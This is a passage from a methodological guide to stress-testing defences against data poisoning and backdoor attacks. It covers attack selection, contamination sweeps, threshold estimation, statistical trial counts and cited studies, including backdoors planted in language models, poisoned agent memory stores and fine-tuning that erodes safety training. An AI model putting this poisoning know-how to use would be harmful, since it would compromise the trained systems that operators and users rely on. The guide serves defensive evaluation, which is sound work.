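Most testers can run only a few attacks, so the attacks should differ in ways that matter to the defence. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are hard to detect in different ways. WaNet, for example, is hard to see in the image but easier to find in the network's internal features, while Adap-Blend is easier to see but harder to find in those features. A tester who uses several visible patches has in effect tried one kind of attack several times. Abad and colleagues also recommend combining established and recent attacks. Of the five attacks that appear most often in the papers they surveyed, the newest dates from 2021.

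A simple attack should stay in the set even when a sophisticated one is available, because a defence designed around subtle attacks can apparently miss an obvious one. In one of the survey's own experiments, BadNets, the basic patch attack, still had an ASR of 93.8% against a defence that groups compatible training examples.

A reasonable minimum is a simple attack, a recent stealthy one and an adaptive one. Suppose they give these ASRs with the defence on, and the tester counts 20% or more as failure:

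| Attack | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 3% | 31% | 78% |
| Stealthy | 4% | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| Adaptive | 6% | 26% | 29% | 60% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 26% | 54% |
| Highest | 6% | 26% | 31% | 78% |

Averaging across attacks would put the first failure at 0.15, but the adaptive attack already succeeds at 0.10. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the tester should use the highest value at each level. But the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Before reporting a failure, the tester should repeat the winning attack with new random seeds and use the repeat runs for the estimate.

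### Whether to redesign the attack at every level

An attack that works well at 3% poison may be a poor choice at 30%, because a large amount of poison can distort what a filter treats as normal. Koh and colleagues compared an attack designed as if the filter's rules stayed fixed with one that updated its poisoned points as those rules shifted. At 3% on a spam task, updating added only a few percentage points to the error. At 30% on a task with two handwritten digits, the fixed version raised error by 1.1 points and the updated version by 7.5. An earlier attack, designed to distort the filter, had raised error by 39 points at the same level of poison. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may explain part of their attack's weakness, so even an updated attack can make a defence look much safer than it is.

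In their sweep, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised one batch of poisoned points, fixed it, and then optimised the next batch with the first in place. The poison at 15% therefore includes all the poison at 7.5%. This saves computation and makes neighbouring levels easier to compare, but the points chosen for the lowest level are still present at 45%, where an attacker starting afresh might choose different ones.

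For a worst-case threshold, the rule that only the amount of poison should vary applies to the conditions under which the attack is designed. The tester can redesign the attack at each level, but should keep the attacker's knowledge, the search method and the computing time allowed the same. The search method can matter more than the time. On the spam task, one of Koh and colleagues' attacks took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while another took 27 seconds.

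To check whether redesigning the attack for each level is worth the effort, a tester can design one attack for a low ratio and another for a ratio near the suspected threshold, then run both attacks at both ratios. If they perform about equally, one design is enough for the whole sweep. If each works better at the ratio it was designed for, the tester should redesign the attack at least for the levels around the threshold.

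The redesigned attacks can also be used to check the search. An attacker who can replace 25% of the items can also replace only 20%, so the best attack at 25% must do at least as much damage as the best one at 20%. If the measured damage is lower at 25% than at 20% by more than chance would explain, the search at 25% has missed a better attack.

### The case for a fixed, realistic attack

Worst-case testing often gives the attacker knowledge that few outsiders would have. Koh and colleagues' attacker sees the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Withholding the test data reduced the error that one attack caused on the spam task from 18.3% to 10.9%. The strongest attack weakened less, from 23.7% to 19.0%. When the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected, the filter that removes badly fitted examples became much more effective.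 An operator deciding how much to spend on a defence may reasonably want to know how it performs against the attackers it is likely to meet.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that their attack should be stealthy because real attackers often don't know which defence is in place, and the attack achieves nothing if the operator notices the poison and discards the dataset. They also argue that heavy contamination can be realistic. Many industrial sensors come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise many more with little extra effort.

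A fixed attack also takes fewer resources and makes defences easier to compare. If every developer tests against the same poisoned datasets, differences in thresholds come from the defences and not from the attackers' skill. With adaptive attacks, a defence may get a high threshold because its tester designed a weak attack.

Developers can tune a defence to a fixed attack, knowingly or not, and attackers can read published defences. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which extends the partition-and-vote method, cites the possibility of stronger adaptive attacks as a reason to want proofs of robustness. A fixed attack is therefore best for comparing defences or checking whether a new version has become worse. To decide how much poison a system can safely tolerate, the operator should use the lowest ratio at which any attack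 succeeded and treat even that as an upper limit.

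## Placing the test levels and estimating the threshold

After choosing an attack, a tester must decide which contamination ratios to test. The aim is to estimate the empirical threshold, the ratio at which a defence fails a stated criterion against the attacks tested. A finite set of levels can only bracket this threshold between the highest tested ratio that passes and the lowest that fails. The tester can narrow the bracket with few runs by fixing the criterion first, testing a few widely spaced levels, and then repeatedly testing the middle of the interval where the result changes from pass to fail.

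### The criterion comes first

The threshold depends on what counts as failure, so a developer who picks the criterion after seeing the curve can pick one that makes the defence look stronger.

Toxicologists face the same choice when they decide how much illness among dosed animals counts as harm. The EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for people assessing chemicals, gives two ways to allow for illness that would have occurred anyway. If P(d) is the share of animals affected at dose d, then

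$$\text{additional risk}=P(d)-P(0),\qquad \text{extra risk}=\frac{P(d)-P(0)}{1-P(0)}.$$

Additional risk and extra risk are equal when P(0) is zero. But if the agent picks the attacker's supplier 25% of the time without poison and 40% of the time with it, the additional risk is 15 percentage points and the extra risk is 15/75, or 20%. A criterion of "20%" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which measure it uses.

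The EPA asks assessors to justify the level of harm they choose. For yes-or-no outcomes, it also asks them to always report the dose that produces 10% extra risk, so that readers can compare chemicals. A sweep could similarly report two thresholds, one for the operator's own criterion and one for a common criterion.

### Wide spacing, then halving

Steps of five percentage points suit a threshold somewhere in the tens of per cent, but many thresholds are far smaller. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, measured how much poison it takes to plant an easily learned backdoor in models with no dedicated defence. Their "resistance point" is roughly the ratio at which the backdoor works half the time:

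| Training data | Examples | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | about 51 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% | about 50 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 |

The highest ratio is 100 times the lowest, and all five are below 0.5%, the lowest poisoned level that Abad and colleagues tested. When the threshold could be this small, each test level should be a fixed multiple of the one before, for example 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models at exponentially increasing ratios from 0.001% to 1%. If they spaced the ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale, each was about 30% higher than the one before.

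Once the tester has a bracket, testing its midpoint halves its width. Suppose a defence passes at 0.20 and fails at 0.25. If it then passes at 0.225, fails at 0.2375 and passes at 0.23125, the threshold lies between 0.23125 and 0.2375. These three extra levels cut the width from 0.05 to about 0.006. A total of h halvings divides the width by 2ʰ.

For levels spaced by factors, the middle of a bracket is the geometric mean of its ends. Between 1% and 10% this is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2%. Halving the bracket this way three times reduces the factor between its ends from 10 to 1.33. The bracket can't be narrower than one item, however. At three poisoned images in CIFAR-10, adding or removing one changes the contamination ratio by a third.

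Halving also relies on every verdict being right and on the failure rate rising steadily with the amount of poison. Suppose an operator tolerates failure in 10% of trained models and the tester reaches a ratio where the true failure rate is 30%. A single model trained there passes 70% of the time, and three models all pass 34% of the time. After a false pass, the search moves to higher ratios and never returns. The tester should therefore repeat the runs at each end of a bracket before trusting it. Once the threshold could easily lie outside the bracket because of chance results, repeating runs is more useful than adding levels.

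### Five definitions of the threshold

Researchers can estimate the threshold as the last level passed, the first level failed, the midpoint or inflection point of the curve, or the ratio at which a fitted curve crosses a tolerated failure rate. Reporting both the last level passed and the first level failed brackets the threshold. Either one alone depends on which levels the tester chose.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced the resistance point as the inflection point, where the backdoor's success stops accelerating with more poison and starts to level off. For simplicity they also allow the midpoint between the lowest and highest success rates. With A(p) for the success rate at poisoned share p, the formula they print looks for the ratio where success is close to

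$$0.5\,\big(A(1)-A(0)\big).$$

This formula gives half the range, which equals the midpoint only if A(0) is zero. If a clean model gives the attacker's answer 10% of the time and a fully poisoned one always does, the formula gives 45% but the midpoint is 55%. In a two-class task where a clean model gives the attacker's answer half the time, the formula gives 25%, which the model exceeds even without poison. The correct midpoint, [A(0) + A(1)]/2, is 75%.

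The inflection point has a different weakness, because it depends on how the tester draws the horizontal axis. A common curve for data of this kind is

$$F(\rho)=\frac{1}{1+(m/\rho)^k},$$

where m is the midpoint and a larger k makes the rise steeper. With ρ on a logarithmic axis, the inflection point is at m. On an ordinary axis it is at

$$\rho=m\left(\frac{k-1}{k+1}\right)^{1/k}$$

for k above 1. When k is 2, this is 0.58m, where the attack succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

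Either version also gives a late warning, because at the midpoint an attack that can reach 100% already works half the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves write that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can still be harmful, for example in a self-driving car.

The resistance point is still useful for comparing training recipes, which is its main purpose in *Mithridates*. Engineers usually don't know which attack to expect, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use one very easy-to-learn test task, which pairs a random pattern covering 5% of the input with a label the tester chooses. They argue that a backdoor with a larger trigger would be pointless, since an attacker who can cover that much of an image can often fool an unpoisoned model.

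On CIFAR-10, the easy task needed 3 images. A backdoor that left the labels unchanged needed 0.018% of the data, or 9 images, and one with a single-pixel trigger needed 0.194%, or 97. Searching over ordinary training settings such as the learning rate raised the easy task's resistance point to 0.032%, or 16 images, but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. It also made the other backdoors tested harder to plant.

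They call the easy task's result an empirical lower bound for realistic backdoors. This bound may not hold for a defended system, because a filter could easily find the large pattern, which they describe as noticeable and easy to detect. A subtler attack might well need fewer images to get past a filter.

### Why toxicologists moved away from the highest harmless dose

For decades, regulators based safe limits for many chemicals on the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose in an experiment that showed no evidence of harm. This is equivalent to the "last level passed". The EPA now prefers a fitted curve, as do More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority.

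Their main objection is that the old method rewards weak experiments. An experiment with few animals is more likely to miss a real effect, so it tends to report a higher harmless dose. In a sweep, a tester who runs fewer trials will likewise tend to report a better defence. At a ratio where an attack succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent trials will show no successes 35% of the time, while thirty will show none only 4% of the time.

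The "harmless" dose may not be harmless. According to More and colleagues, its estimated effect averages close to 10% across studies with yes-or-no outcomes. The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* cites Slob, who in 2014 called it a prominent misconception that the dose has no effect. The old method also can't identify a harmless dose if even the lowest dose tested does harm, and it doesn't account for how steeply the harm rises with dose.

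To find a benchmark dose, the assessor chooses a small level of harm, such as 10% extra risk, fits a curve to the results at all doses, and reads off the dose at which the curve reaches that level. To set limits, the assessor uses the lower end of that dose's confidence interval instead of the central estimate. A small or noisy experiment has a wide interval, and thus usually a lower limit, which gives researchers a reason to collect more data.

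The EPA notes that if harm jumps from nothing to nearly the maximum between two neighbouring doses, the data show little more than that the benchmark dose lies between those two. *MemAudit*'s results have roughly this pattern, so fitting a smooth curve to them would add little. A curve also normally can't have more adjustable parameters than there are dose groups.

In a simulation study described in the guidance, the narrowest intervals came from designs with two doses that caused harm above the background rate, one of them near the chosen level of harm. The worst designs had only one such dose, and its effect was far above the chosen level. For a sweep, this suggests adding levels where the defence sometimes fails to those where it never or always fails.

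### How many trials a verdict needs

Call each test a trial, and say that the defence fails a trial when the attack succeeds. If it fails none of n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound u on its true failure rate satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The EPA gives upper limits of 31%, 17% and 7% when none of 10, 20 or 50 animals respond, respectively. These limits are higher than the formula's because they match the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

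The formula can be rearranged to give the number of trials needed. To show with 95% confidence that a defence fails less than 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 trials without a failure. For 5% the number is 59, and for 1% it is 299. If the defence fails even once, the tester needs more trials.

Intermediate results are much less certain than they look. Six failures in ten trials give a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 26% to 88%. If *MemAudit*'s sweep used ten questions per level, GPT-4o's 60% at ρ = 0.25 still counts as a failure under a 20-point criterion, but its 0% at ρ = 0.20 doesn't establish a pass, because the true rate could be as high as 26%.

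At each level, the defence passes if the whole interval is below the tolerated rate and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the tester needs to run more trials at that level before the search moves on. The tester should set a maximum number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

### Counting trained models instead of test questions

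These calculations assume that trials are independent, but trials that use the same trained model are not. If the backdoor took hold in that model, it will probably work on most of the test images, and if it didn't, it will work on almost none. Toxicologists face a similar problem because pups from one litter tend to respond alike, so in experiments on pregnant animals the EPA treats the mother, not the pup, as the experimental unit.

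Suppose a tester trains five models at one ratio and tests each on 100 triggered images, getting ASRs of 1%, 2%, 3%, 95% and 97%. Pooling the images gives 198 successes out of 500, or about 40%, with an apparent 95% interval of 35% to 44%. No model's ASR is near that range. If the tester counts models instead, the backdoor took hold in two out of five, and the interval is 5% to 85%.

A standard formula shows how much the extra images are worth. With M models and T test images each, the effective number of independent trials is about

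$$\frac{MT}{1+(T-1)r},$$

where r is the correlation between results from the same model. If r is 0.9, the 500 results are worth between five and six independent ones. If it is 0.01, they are worth about 250. More test images make the ASR of each model more precise, but they can't show how often training produces a backdoored model.

Abad and colleagues checked how much results vary between runs by repeating one experiment ten times for each defence. Every run used CIFAR-100, the same type of network and the BadNets patch attack at 0.5% poison. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A sweep with one run per level could put such a defence on either side of a failure criterion by chance.

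They recommend repeated runs and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. This is clearly better than a single run, but a mean and standard deviation can hide two separate groups. For the five invented models, the mean would be 40% and the standard deviation 51 points. A reader would be unlikely to guess from those figures that every model was either nearly clean or almost completely compromised. With so few runs, it is better to list every result.

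Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, so running each one ten times would take more than four and a half years on the same equipment. A tester can do most of the repeats at levels near the threshold, since a few runs are usually enough to show a clear failure far above it.

Each repeat should redraw everything that would differ if the attack happened again, including the model's starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of items to poison. If the defence repairs a trained model, running it ten times on the same model measures only the variation in the repair. An agent's memory involves no retraining, so the unit to repeat is usually the memory store. Putting a hundred questions to one poisoned store shows only how that store behaves. The tester has to build new stores with newly written poison to learn how well the cleaner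 works in general.

Ke and Avella Medina deal with a related source of variation, which is that their threshold breakdown point changes from sample to sample. They estimate this variation by giving the observations random weights and recalculating the breakdown point many times. This is quick for an estimator such as the median, but a neural network would have to be retrained each time.

### An invented sweep, from counts to a threshold

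The numbers in this example are invented. An operator wants to know how much poison an image filter can handle. They count a trained model as failed if its ASR is 20% or more, and they tolerate failure in up to 10% of models. Without the filter, the attack works in every model from 0.1% poison upwards, so a pass at those levels is evidence that the filter works.

The tester first trains three models at each of five ratios: 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. All three fail at 10% and none fail at the lower ratios, which brackets the threshold between 1% and 10%. Two of three models fail at 3.2%, the geometric mean of 1% and 10%. None fail at 1.8%, the geometric mean of 1% and 3.2%.

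The bracket is now 1.8% to 3.2%, but the evidence for it is thin, because no failures in three models allows a true rate of up to 63%. The tester therefore trains 20 new models at each of six ratios:

| ρ | Models failed | Share | 95% interval | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% | 0% |
| 1.0% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% | 1% |
| 1.8% | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% | 8% |
| 3.2% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23–68% | 44% |
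| 5.6% | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62–97% | 88% |
| 10% | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% | 99% |

The whole sweep requires training 141 models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 to 10 minutes to train a small CIFAR-10 model, and at that speed one graphics card could train all 141 in about a day.

The fitted curve is F(ρ) from above, which starts at zero when there is no poison. That is reasonable here, because ordinary errors on ten balanced classes would almost never give an ASR of 20%. The tester chooses m and k to make the observed counts as probable as possible. If f of the 20 models failed at a given level, this means maximising the sum over the five poisoned levels of

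$$f\ln F(\rho)+(20-f)\ln\big(1-F(\rho)\big).$$

The best fit has m = 3.35% and k = 3.84. The curve reaches a tolerated failure rate t at

$$\rho_t=m\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With t = 0.10, the threshold is 3.35% × (1/9)^(1/3.84), or about 1.9%.

To find the interval, the tester tries other values of the threshold. For each value, they find the best curve that passes through 10% at that ratio, and keep the value if the curve's sum is within 1.92 of the maximum. The kept values give an approximate 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.4%. With a quarter as many models, the interval would be roughly twice as wide on a logarithmic scale.

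The same data give different thresholds under the other definitions:

| Definition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Last level with no more than 10% of models failed | 1.8% |
| First level with more than 10% failed | 3.2% |
| Midpoint of the fitted curve | 3.35% |
| Inflection point, ordinary axis | 2.9% |
| Fitted curve reaches 10% | 1.9% (1.4–2.4%) |

The last level passed, 1.8%, is close to the fitted threshold only because the tester placed a level there. Without that level, the last level passed would have been 1.0%. At the midpoint, half the trained models would have a working backdoor, five times the rate the operator tolerates.

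For a safety decision, the operator should start from the lower end of the interval, 1.4%. The interval allows for chance variation between models, but not for a stronger attack or a wrong choice of curve. To deal with the choice of curve, More and colleagues average over a set of plausible shapes. A rougher check is enough here, since joining the observed shares with straight lines puts the crossing at 1.8%.

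The assumed shape of the curve matters much more for a stricter tolerance. If the operator accepted failure in only 1% of models, the same formula would give a threshold of 1.0%. None of the 20 models failed at that ratio, but 20 models are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%, so the threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed curve. To show directly that the failure rate at any one ratio is below 1%, the tester would need at least 299 models without a failure.

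## Curves with no single threshold

Halving a bracket finds a threshold only if a defence gets steadily worse as poison increases. A claim such as "safe below 2%" relies on the same assumption, because the tester has checked only a few levels below 2%. Some published curves rise and then fall, while others climb gradually or hardly move.

Raising the limit on poison can't reduce the damage done by the best attack within that limit, because the attacker can always use less. But most sweeps run one fixed attack with the full amount of poison at each level, and some defences handle a large amount better than a small one.

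### When more poison is easier to remove

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested defences on CIFAR-10 at poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Four of the defences fine-tune the poisoned model on clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. For these four, ASR generally rose at first as the poisoning ratio increased, then fell sharply.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues looked at plain fine-tuning against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack. Fine-tuning changed the activity of the network's neurons much more at 10% poison than at 5%, and weakened the backdoor more. Before fine-tuning, the model with 5% poison already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the model with 10%. They suggest that a model that already fits the clean images has little left to learn from them, so its weights barely move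 and the backdoor survives, while a model that fits them less well changes more and loses the backdoor.

This explanation is plausible, but 10% is a special level for this clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 because every training image of the target class then carries the trigger. The model never sees a clean example of that class. If it were 99% accurate on the other nine classes, an overall accuracy of 92% would mean an accuracy of only about 29% on the target class. Fine-tuning would have to teach the model that class almost from scratch, which could easily disrupt the backdoor. An attack that relabels images from other classes would leave most of the target class intact at 10%, so it would be a better test of the general explanation.

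The same problem affects the other two detailed comparisons of 5% with 10%. Against the label-consistent attack, ABL isolated 500 images that had been learned quickly, for the network to unlearn. None were poisoned at 5%, but all 500 were at 10%. ANP removes neurons that seem to belong to a backdoor. Against SIG, another clean-label attack, it removed 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%. After the defence, the poisoned images still clustered together in the network's features at 5%, but not at 10%.

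Most of the defences that filter out poisoned images got steadily worse with more poison. If a filter always catches 90% of the poison, ten times as many poisoned images means ten times as many that get through. The curve can turn downwards if the filter's catch rate also rises with the amount of poison. Suppose a filter works on 50,000 images, and the attack succeeds whenever at least 100 poisoned images remain (the numbers are invented):

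| ρ | Poisoned images | Share caught | Poisoned images left | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0% | 50 | passes |
| 0.5% | 250 | 20% | 200 | fails |
| 1% | 500 | 50% | 250 | fails |
| 5% | 2,500 | 98% | 50 | passes |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99% | 50 | passes |

A tester who ran only 0.1%, 5% and 10% would see three passes and could conclude that the filter was safe up to 10%.

### A decoy that works better with more poison

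The defence that Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026 depends on the model learning the backdoor quickly. They add a shallow side branch that runs from the image straight to the network's final classifier. The poisoned images all share a simple trigger, which the side branch learns within the first few epochs, while ordinary objects mostly need the deeper main network. Extra terms in the training loss then push the side branch and the main network towards different answers, so that the main network doesn't also learn the backdoor. After training, the developer removes the side branch.

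Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 1% to 50% and got an ASR near zero in most cases. They report that the side branch learned the backdoor faster and more completely as poison increased. Their ImageNet results for the basic patch attack, BadNets, include one clear example:

| Network | ASR at 1%, defence off | ASR at 1%, defence on | ASR at 10%, defence off | ASR at 10%, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
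| Small (ViT-T) | 0.19% | 0.13% | 97.89% | 0.76% |
| Medium (ViT-S) | 0.15% | 0.14% | 98.12% | 0.61% |
| Large (ViT-B) | 97.02% | 1.26% | 97.27% | 0.08% |

In the large network, the attack without the defence was about equally strong at 1% and 10% poison, and the defended ASR was lower at 10%. In the other two networks, the defended ASR seems to rise with more poison, but the attack failed at 1% even without the defence, so the 1% runs can't show whether the defence works. The average defended ASR over the three networks is about 0.5% at both levels, which hides these differences.

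Clean accuracy was lower at both ends of the 1–50% range. With no poison, the defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.19% to 90.37%. At 1% poison, accuracy was relatively low for BadNets and Blended because the side branch had also learned some easy ordinary patterns. Accuracy also fell above 30% poison for WaNet and above 40% for Dynamic. These two attacks also put triggers on extra images without changing their labels, so at 50% poison only 30% of the images were untouched for WaNet and 40% for Dynamic.

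For a defence like this, the most important levels to test may be the lowest ones at which the attack works. Zhu and colleagues started their sweep at 1%, so it can't rule out failures at lower levels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted several backdoors in undefended CIFAR-10 models with less than 0.2% poison.

For clean-label attacks, Zhu and colleagues measured the poisoning rate in this sweep as a share of the target class, so "50%" on the horizontal axis means only 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes. They also left out two of these attacks at 1% because the attacks were too weak at that rate.

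### A falling average can come from a missing attack

Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 seem to show both rising and falling curves. Between 0.5% and 20% poison, average ASR rose from 41.4% to 95.3% after Spectral Signatures, a filter for outliers in a network's internal features, but fell from 34.3% to 20.7% after PDB, which plants the defender's own protective backdoor. ASR was also lower at 20% than at 0.5% after NAD, a fine-tuning defence, and after Trap and Replace, an earlier decoy method.

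But one of the five attacks, Narcissus, could not run at the higher levels, because it is a clean-label attack and an entire CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the dataset. The average at 0.5% can therefore cover five attacks, while the average at 20% can cover only four. Narcissus was also one of the hardest to stop. Abad and colleagues report that PDB and NAD held simpler triggers to an ASR of 1% or less, while Narcissus evaded defences that inspect pixels or parameters.

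A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let N be the ASR of Narcissus after a defence at 0.5% poison. If the average gives all five attacks equal weight, the other four had an average ASR of

$$\frac{5\times\text{reported average}-N}{4}.$$

If N was 100%, the other four attacks had an average ASR of 17.9% against PDB at 0.5% poison, and a slightly higher one at 20% poison. Their average fell only if N was below about 89%, so the fall in PDB's overall average is weak evidence that it works better with more poison. For Spectral Signatures, the other four attacks averaged between 27% and 52% at 0.5% poison whatever the value of N, so the missing attack can't explain the rise to 95.3%. Some of that rise may still come from attacks that were weak at 0.5% even without a defence.

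Plotting each attack separately is the best way to avoid this problem. If the tester also wants an average, it should cover only the attacks that ran at every contamination level.

### Gradual curves

Some kinds of damage grow with the amount of poison without any obvious point of failure. Halder and colleagues, for example, fitted the power law Δ ≈ Cεᵃ to the rise Δ in a language model's perplexity as the poisoned share ε grew. They inserted conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or an answer in French, then measured the damage on ordinary text without the trigger.

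If an operator can tolerate a rise of η, the power law gives a threshold of

$$\varepsilon_\eta=\left(\frac{\eta}{C}\right)^{1/a}.$$

The choice of η fully determines where this threshold falls on a given curve, since nothing in the curve itself marks a boundary. The exponent matters a great deal too. Suppose a tester finds that 10% poison raises perplexity by 4% and uses the power law to estimate the threshold for a smaller rise:

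| Exponent a | Threshold for a 1% rise | Threshold for a 2% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.1% |

The standard prediction is a = 2 because a little poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The growth is quadratic because the loss is flat to first order at the best weights for clean data. A tester who assumed this exponent when the real one was 0.5 would set the threshold for a 1% rise eight times too high.

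Halder and colleagues argue that rare examples with a very large influence can produce other exponents. In a simplified regression model, they found that the exponent also depends on the amount of data per feature. When data is scarce, poison reaches few features but badly distorts each one. When data is plentiful, poison reaches every feature, but many clean examples dilute it. For one distribution of the data, the exponent was 0.5 when data was scarce and 1 when it was plentiful.

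Applying this model to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave open. In their training runs, the exponent started near 1, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. They warn that the power law may not hold for arbitrarily small amounts of poison. A tester should therefore measure the curve near the poisoning level of interest, at the stage of training that the operator will use.

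Halder and colleagues didn't test a defence. If a filter removed a fixed share s of the poison and the rest acted like a smaller dose, the damage at every poisoning level would be (1 − s)ᵃ times what it was without the filter. Removing 90% of the poison would cut the damage to a tenth when a = 1, but only to about a third when a = 0.5. The defended curve would still be gradual in both cases.

### Flat curves

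*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes a defence whose results barely change with the amount of poison. It protects a language model's safety training while a developer fine-tunes the model for a new task. At each step, the defence checks how much less likely the model has become to give each of a set of safe answers. If too many have become much less likely, it changes the update by the smallest amount that would correct this.

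They took Qwen-3.5-4B, first trained it on 5,000 safe answers, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, some of which were harmful requests with harmful answers. The harm score is the share of 700 new harmful requests for which a classifier put the probability that the model's answer was harmful above 0.4. The figures are averages over three random seeds:

| Task and defence | 5% poison | 10% | 25% | 50% |
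|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, off | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Sentiment, on | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| News topics, off | 43.4% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| News topics, on | 32.7% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| Maths, off | 47.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Maths, on | 38.6% | 38.9% | 40.4% | 36.0% |

The defence clearly helps, but the sweep has no fine-tuning run at 0% poison. Entesari and Fazlyab instead compare the results with the model before it was fine-tuned for the task, which had a harm score of 35.0%. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so the 7.5-point increase to 42.5% in the undefended sentiment model may come partly from ordinary fine-tuning. The sweep also doesn't show whether the defended score changes between 0% and 5%, where the first 50 harmful examples enter the data.

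A harm score can stay flat as the contamination ratio rises and still be unacceptably high. An operator who allows a harm score of at most 10% would fail this defence at every tested ratio, while one who allows a 10-point rise above the original 35.0% would pass it at every tested ratio, so neither would find a threshold in that range.

Harm scores can also stay flat while the model gets worse at its task. A defence that undid the fine-tuning, for example, would produce a perfectly flat harm curve. On maths, accuracy with the defence on fell from 39.5% at 5% poison to 26.7% at 50%, although accuracy at 50% varied widely between seeds. Without the defence, it fell only from 66.5% to 63.3%. SafeLoRA, another defence in the comparison, kept the maths harm score between 35% and 37%, but its accuracy never exceeded 15%, below the 17% the model scored before fine-tuning.

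Three seeds are also too few to show that a curve is flat. On the sentiment task, the defended score rose by 2.9 points between 5% and 50% poison. If the runs are independent, their spread gives a 95% interval for this change from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of nearly 10. To call a curve flat, a tester should choose the largest change that would be unimportant, then run enough seeds to get the whole interval inside that limit.

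### What to report instead

For all these curves, the tester should publish the results at every level, with the defence on and off, along with clean accuracy and the number of runs. If the verdict changes more than once, the report should list every interval in which it changes. The invented filter's verdict changes between 0.1% and 0.5% and again between 1% and 5%, so reporting only one of these intervals would mislead an operator.

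The tester should also report the worst level in the tested range. For an attacker who can poison up to a share b of the data, the relevant quantity is

$$W(b)=\max_{\rho\le b}\mathrm{ASR}(\rho).$$

W can't fall as b grows. For the invented filter, an attacker limited to 0.1% fails, while one limited to 10% can succeed by using only 1%. Plotting W next to the original curve gives the operator a usable limit for this attack even when the original curve falls. The tester should repeat the worst level with new seeds before reporting its value, as with the strongest of several attacks.

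To avoid missing a failure at low ratios, the tester should try widely spaced ratios across the whole range before narrowing any part of it by halving, and should test several ratios just above the one at which the attack starts to work without the defence. For a gradual curve, the report can give the damage at a few standard ratios, along with any fitted exponent and its interval.

When a defence passes at every ratio tested, the tester should report finding no failure up to the highest ratio, and give the criterion, the attacks, the ratios and the number of runs at each. For Entesari and Fazlyab's sentiment sweep, the report could read: "With three seeds at each of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% poison, the average harm score never exceeded 35%. We did not test 0%."

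## Why a defence can fail suddenly

In some sweeps, a small increase in poison takes a defence from complete success to frequent failure. In *MemAudit*, the attack success rate on question answering after cleaning rose from 0% at ρ = 0.20 to between 40% and 70% at ρ = 0.25. A jump like this can have at least five causes: training may have a mathematical limit, poison may become a local majority, the defence may run out of deletions, a yes-or-no score may hide a gradual change, or the test levels may be too far apart.

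An operator needs to know what caused a sudden failure because the remedies differ. Raising a limit on deletions may be easy, but a defence that estimates what normal data looks like from poisoned data needs a redesign. If the failure only looks sudden because of how the defence is scored or how widely the tested contamination levels are spaced, the defence may already have been weakening at levels it passed.

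### A limit in the learning problem

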